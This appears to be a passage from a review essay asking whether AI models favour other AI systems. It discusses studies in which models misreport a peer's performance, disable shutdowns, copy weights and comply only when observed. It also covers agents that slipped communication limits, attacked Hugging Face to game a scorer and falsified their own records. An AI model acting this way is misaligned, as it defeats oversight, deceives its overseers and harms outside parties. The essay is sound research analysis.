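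A high estimate of an AI engineer's salary isn't a sign of loyalty to AI systems, since the engineer is human. The models' low ratings of prose labelled "AI" and high ratings of AI as a career are also consistent with the models repeating common human views, since many people think that AI is a good field to work in and that AI writes badly.

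## How models treat AI and human counterparts

If a model identifies with AI systems, it should favor them even when there is no text to read, either by giving an AI counterpart more points than a human one or by trying harder to protect it. Familiarity with a text should have no effect in such cases.

Other explanations remain possible. A model might cooperate with an AI system because it expects the system to reason the same way, or protect it because the two have worked together. The most informative experiments therefore put a person in the AI system's place and keep everything else the same, but few researchers have run them.

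### Dividing points between two groups

Wang and colleagues adapted Tajfel's minimal-group experiment, in which people divided points between members of arbitrary groups. They used 64 agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the first version, they split the agents at random into two equal groups. In the second, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group was entirely human.

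On each trial, an agent divided points between two others, knowing only which group each belonged to. It picked one of 13 columns, each giving a payoff to both recipients. When the recipients came from different groups, column 1 gave the most to the agent's own group and column 7 treated both recipients alike. Across three versions of the payoffs, the outsider lost roughly two points, one point or half a point for each point the fellow member gained. The table shows the payoffs in two of the columns, with the fellow member's first, and the average column the agents chose.

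| Outsider's loss per point gained | Column 1 | Column 7 | Average choice, other group agents | Average choice, other group human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points | 12 and −21 | 0 and 0 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| One point | 18 and 6 | 12 and 12 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half a point | 19 and −14 | −2 and −2 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When the other group also consisted of agents, the agents favoured their own group with all three sets of payoffs. In the middle row, for example, the average choice was close to column 4, which gives 15 points to the fellow member and 9 to the outsider. When both recipients came from the same group, the average choice was always between 6.47 and 7.05, so the agents had no general preference for low-numbered columns. When Wang and colleagues reversed one set of payoffs so that high-numbered columns favoured the agent's own group, the choices moved to the high-numbered end.

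The bottom row overstates the favouritism. The two recipients together get 5 points in column 1 and lose 4 in column 7, so an agent that only wanted a large total would also avoid the middle. It could get the same total in column 13, which favours the outsider, and might use group membership only to choose between the two ends. The other rows don't have this problem. In the middle row, the total is 24 in nearly every column. In the top row, the recipients together lose 9 points in column 1 and nothing in column 7, and the agents still favoured their own group even though it lowered the total.

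The favouritism disappeared when the other group was human. Agents' choices between a fellow agent and a human did not differ significantly from their choices between two members of the same group.

### Whether a norm suppresses the favouritism

The agents favoured their own group less when the other group was human, which is the opposite of what identification with AI systems predicts. The arbitrary boundary between the groups was then also the boundary between AI and people, so agents that cared about the second boundary should have favoured their own group at least as strongly as in the version without humans.

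Wang and colleagues attribute the result to two separate processes. The first is a tendency, absorbed from human writing, to favour one's own group. The second is a learned norm of treating humans fairly, which suppresses the first whenever an agent believes it is dealing with people. In support, they report that the favouritism returned when agents came to doubt that the other group was human.

The return of the favouritism fits the idea of a norm and isn't a sign of hidden hostility to humans. An agent that no longer believes the other group is human is in the same situation as agents in the first version of the experiment, where both groups were agents, and it behaves as they did.

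A norm about humans is only one possible explanation for why the favouritism disappeared. The agents may have assumed that points matter to real people but not to simulated ones, so taking 21 points from another agent would seem harmless. Any description of the other group might also have had the same effect, by giving the agents something to consider besides the letter A or B. Wang and colleagues did not test other descriptions, such as a group of teachers or a group of AI systems from another company.

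The agents may not have been responding as AI systems. Their profiles described each as a middle-school boarding student with a name, an age and interests. One agent gave 19 points to a member of its own group and −14 to an outsider, and cited rewarding its "classmate" as the reason. The first version of the experiment therefore resembles a re-enactment of Tajfel's work with schoolboys, and the model may have continued the story as such stories usually go. In the second version, an agent playing a human student was told that the other students were human, which may have made them seem less like outsiders.

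A better test would mix AI agents and humans within groups. For example, an agent that knows it is an AI system could be placed in an otherwise human group A and asked to divide points between a human in group A and an AI system in group B. It will favour the human if it cares about the arbitrary groups, and the AI system if it identifies with other AI systems. Wang and colleagues' design can't separate these motives because its groups were never mixed. The study also used one small model, and larger or newer ones could behave differently.

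### Protecting another model from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, used a simulation with higher stakes than points in a game. It tested whether a model would disobey its instructions in order to keep another model running, a behaviour the paper calls peer-preservation.

The model under test worked for a fictional AI company, where it either evaluated another model, the peer, or managed files on a server that held the peer's weights, the learned numbers a model needs to run. If it did the job as instructed, the peer would be shut down or deleted. Nobody asked the model to prevent this. A company document, its prompt or a stored memory described how the two had worked together in the past. This history was good, neutral or bad, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of ten, respectively.

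All eight models protected the peer in at least some conditions. Three came from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5), two from Google (Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) and one from OpenAI (GPT-5.2). Some models misreported the peer's performance, and others interfered with the shutdown or moved the peer's weights to safety. In some runs, a model followed its instructions only when it believed people were watching.

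The highest rate for any combination of model, task and history was 99%, which is weak evidence of typical behaviour. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an earlier version of the study with seven of the models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer with a good history in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro moved the peer's weights in up to 97%.

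Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly, refusing tasks that would lead to the peer's shutdown, calling them unethical, and arguing that the peer deserved a chance to appeal. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that she did not know why Haiku behaved so differently from the other models. Kahn points out that the document Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour includes plans to preserve the weights of retired models. Claude could have learned from this that deleting a model is a serious matter, although the document contains no instruction to protect other models.

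### What the peer's history suggests

The models protected peers with a good history more than peers with a bad one. Group membership can't explain the difference, because all the peers were AI systems. The models seem to have responded partly to the relationship described in the files, much as an employee might cover for a helpful colleague.

The models also protected some peers they recognised as uncooperative. This fits identification better, since a loyal member of a group might defend even its unpleasant members. But a model that avoids causing harm, and counts shutdown as harm, would do the same. Both explanations predict some protection for every AI peer, so comparisons among AI peers can't distinguish the two explanations.

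Models were also more likely to protect themselves when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in an average of 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without one. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its own shutdown would leave the peer without its partner. This reasoning again concerns a bond between two partners in a story and does not require any view about AI systems in general.

The researchers leave the cause open. According to Kahn, their possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm resulting from safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve the peer. *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, the group behind the study, says the term "peer-preservation" is purely descriptive and does not imply consciousness or genuine intent.

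Song's team argues that pressure to complete a task can't explain why the models protected their peers. Earlier experiments had found models resisting their own shutdown, but Kahn reports that Google DeepMind traced much of this to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal, and that the behaviour nearly vanished without such language. Song said that her team's prompts contained no such language. In her experiments, protecting the peer also interfered with the assigned task, so the task gave the model no reason to do it.

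Role-play is harder to rule out, because a file describing a trusted partner, followed by news that the partner is about to be switched off, is a familiar opening for a story about loyalty. Berkeley RDI notes that the behaviour also appeared in Gemini CLI, a tool developers use for real work. That makes the result more relevant to practice, but the models were still given the same kind of story and may have been role-playing there too.

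### Replacing the AI peer with a person

In April 2026, Song told Kahn that her team had not yet tested whether models would act the same way to save a human employee's job. Independent researchers later tested this when they repeated part of the study. They kept the relationship history but replaced the AI peer with a human colleague who would be fired if the model gave them a low score.

Across the four models tested, peer-preservation rates for AI peers and human colleagues did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that peer-preservation does not appear to reflect a loyalty specific to AI. They suggested that models may instead attribute too much moral standing to other agents, and noted that disobeying instructions is a problem whoever benefits.

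To check that the tested models had registered the change of counterpart, another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read their reports. It classified the counterpart as a person in at least 99.8% of the human runs and as an AI system in at least 95.7% of the AI runs, so the result can't be due to the models missing the change.

This is the most direct test of identification in the research on peer-preservation, and the result counts against identification. However, the test was not very sensitive. The main replication used 50 runs for each combination of model, task and history. If a model protected an AI peer in 25 of 50 runs and a person in 20 of 50, the difference would be ten percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to 29. Any single comparison could therefore miss a moderate preference for AI peers, though probably not a very large one.

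The stakes also differed, since a dismissed employee loses a job while a model that is shut down may cease to exist. Models might protect the AI peer more if they tried to prevent the greater loss, or the employee more if they cared more about people. These two tendencies could cancel out and produce equal rates. An experimenter could reduce the problem by threatening both with the same thing, such as a transfer to other work.

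The researchers tested human counterparts only in the version where the model learned about the relationship from a stored memory. They used GPT-4.1-mini to score some of the behaviour and checked only 50 of its scores by hand. When they tried to reproduce the original results, their rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten points of the published ones, but their rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings, perhaps because Google had changed the model. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

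Further tests found little evidence of a stable attachment to AI. More reasoning before acting increased peer-preservation in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Among five Qwen3.5 models, smaller ones generally protected the peer more than larger ones. We might expect larger models to protect it more if the behavior depended on a model understanding that it is also an AI, though small models may simply be worse at following instructions.

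Even a precise version of this test would not show whether a model would save an AI peer or a human partner if it could save only one. Experimenters have to force that choice to find out, and the original team has adopted this design in later work.

### Playing a game against oneself

Researchers can also use games to study how models treat a counterpart without showing them its prose. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested whether models cooperate more when they believe they are playing against themselves. The models played a public goods game, which economists use to study the conflict between private and shared interests.

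The game lasted 20 rounds. In each round, both players received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. If a player contributed C points and the two players together contributed T, the player's gain for the round was

gain = (10 − C) + (1.6 × T)/2

Each player therefore got back 0.8 points for every point they contributed, so either could gain by keeping everything. But each got 16 points if both contributed everything, compared with 10 if both kept everything.

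The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or by the model's own name. In the first two experiments the name was false, because GPT-4o always played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3 235B. The prompt also told each model to pursue the common good or its own gain, or gave neither instruction. Each combination of instructions ran for 100 games.

The table shows how much the average contribution changed, in points per round, when the prompt gave the model's own name instead of "another AI agent". It covers only games in which both players had the same instructions.

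| Model | Experiment | Common good | Neutral | Own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | First | −2.25 | +0.51 | +2.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | First | −0.44 | +0.47 | +3.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | First | −1.10 | +0.19 | +1.96 |
| Qwen3 235B | First | −2.83 | +0.11 | +2.64 |
| GPT-4o | Second | −0.47 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Second | −0.26 | +0.18 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Second | +0.35 | −0.17 | −0.47 |
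| Qwen3 235B | Second | −0.08 | −0.40 | −0.63 |

In the first experiment, models pursuing their own gain contributed more when they believed they were playing against themselves, while models pursuing the common good contributed less. Loyalty to a copy of oneself could explain the increase but not the decrease.

A selfish player can have a good reason to cooperate with a copy of itself. If the copy will probably make the same choice, the realistic outcomes are that both contribute and get 16 points each or both refuse and get 10, so contributing is the better choice. Long and Teplica found some signs of this reasoning, since models occasionally mentioned that their opponent had similar reasoning abilities. Long and Teplica also suggest that the models pursuing the common good may have been wary of being exploited.

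The results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompts. In the first experiment, the prompt repeated the rules and the opponent's name before every round and asked for the model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4's responses sometimes treated this as suspicious, and in one game counted the reminders and objected to their "increasing emphasis on the competitive framing". In the second experiment, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders and no longer asked for reasoning. Most of the changes in the table then became much smaller, and some reversed.

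In a third experiment, the models actually played against copies of themselves, in groups of four. When the other players were identified by the model's own name, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more when pursuing the common good, the opposite of its behavior in the first experiment. Llama 4 Maverick contributed more when pursuing the common good and less when pursuing its own gain. Knowing an opponent's name can clearly change how a model plays, but the direction of the change depends on the model, the instructions and the number of players.

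The game tests identification with a copy rather than with AI systems as a group, because the opponent in both conditions was an AI. Long and Teplica propose a human opponent as a next step. Even then, a difference would need careful interpretation, because a model might expect people to play less predictably than AI systems. An allocation task like Wang and colleagues' avoids much of this problem because the recipients don't respond.

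### Cooperation during the Hugging Face attack

Agents have also cooperated on a large scale when no one had set out to study cooperation. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents from communicating with each other, but some found a way to do so. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

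Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent acted as coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments, parts of which other agents passed on. Agents often reacted to the message board with excitement, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

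The agents had a simpler reason to work together than uniting against people. Many had received tasks that were impossible because the flaw they were meant to exploit could not be exploited. They could pass only by deceiving the program that scored their work, and any method that worked for one agent would work for the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

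A shared problem predicts this cooperation as well as a shared AI identity does. All of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were AI systems, but those that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Agents with the same task also formed their own teams. Both facts suggest that agents cooperated based on what they needed.

The agents also often lost little by helping. An agent that shares a discovery still has it, and may get another in return. Competing companies pool research for similar reasons, without any affection for each other. The message board had no people for the agents to work with instead, so their behaviour can't show a preference for AI partners over human ones.

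Some agents ran experiments that put their own task at risk to gain information for what they called the "collective". This is harder to explain by self-interest, but some of these agents believed they would fail anyway, because they had already obtained the answer by a forbidden route and thought the scorer would disqualify them if it noticed. They had little to lose by taking a risk for others, and might have benefited themselves if someone found a way to hide the evidence.

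The agents may still have had some concern for the group. They also warned newcomers not to look at the forbidden answers, which helped the newcomers directly. But a newcomer who had not seen the answer was also more useful for later experiments, so the warnings are consistent with both motives. At least one agent refused to take part after judging the activity malicious, so being one AI system among others did not determine what an agent would do.

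The agents' written reasoning is the main evidence about their motives, and it is incomplete. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing some communication. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, an agent had falsified small parts of its own record.

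To test whether the agents were loyal to AI systems, researchers would have to repeat the situation with different partners. They could give an agent the chance to help a partner with a different task, when helping would put the agent at a disadvantage and it could expect nothing in return. They would describe the partner as an AI system in half of the runs and as a person in the rest.
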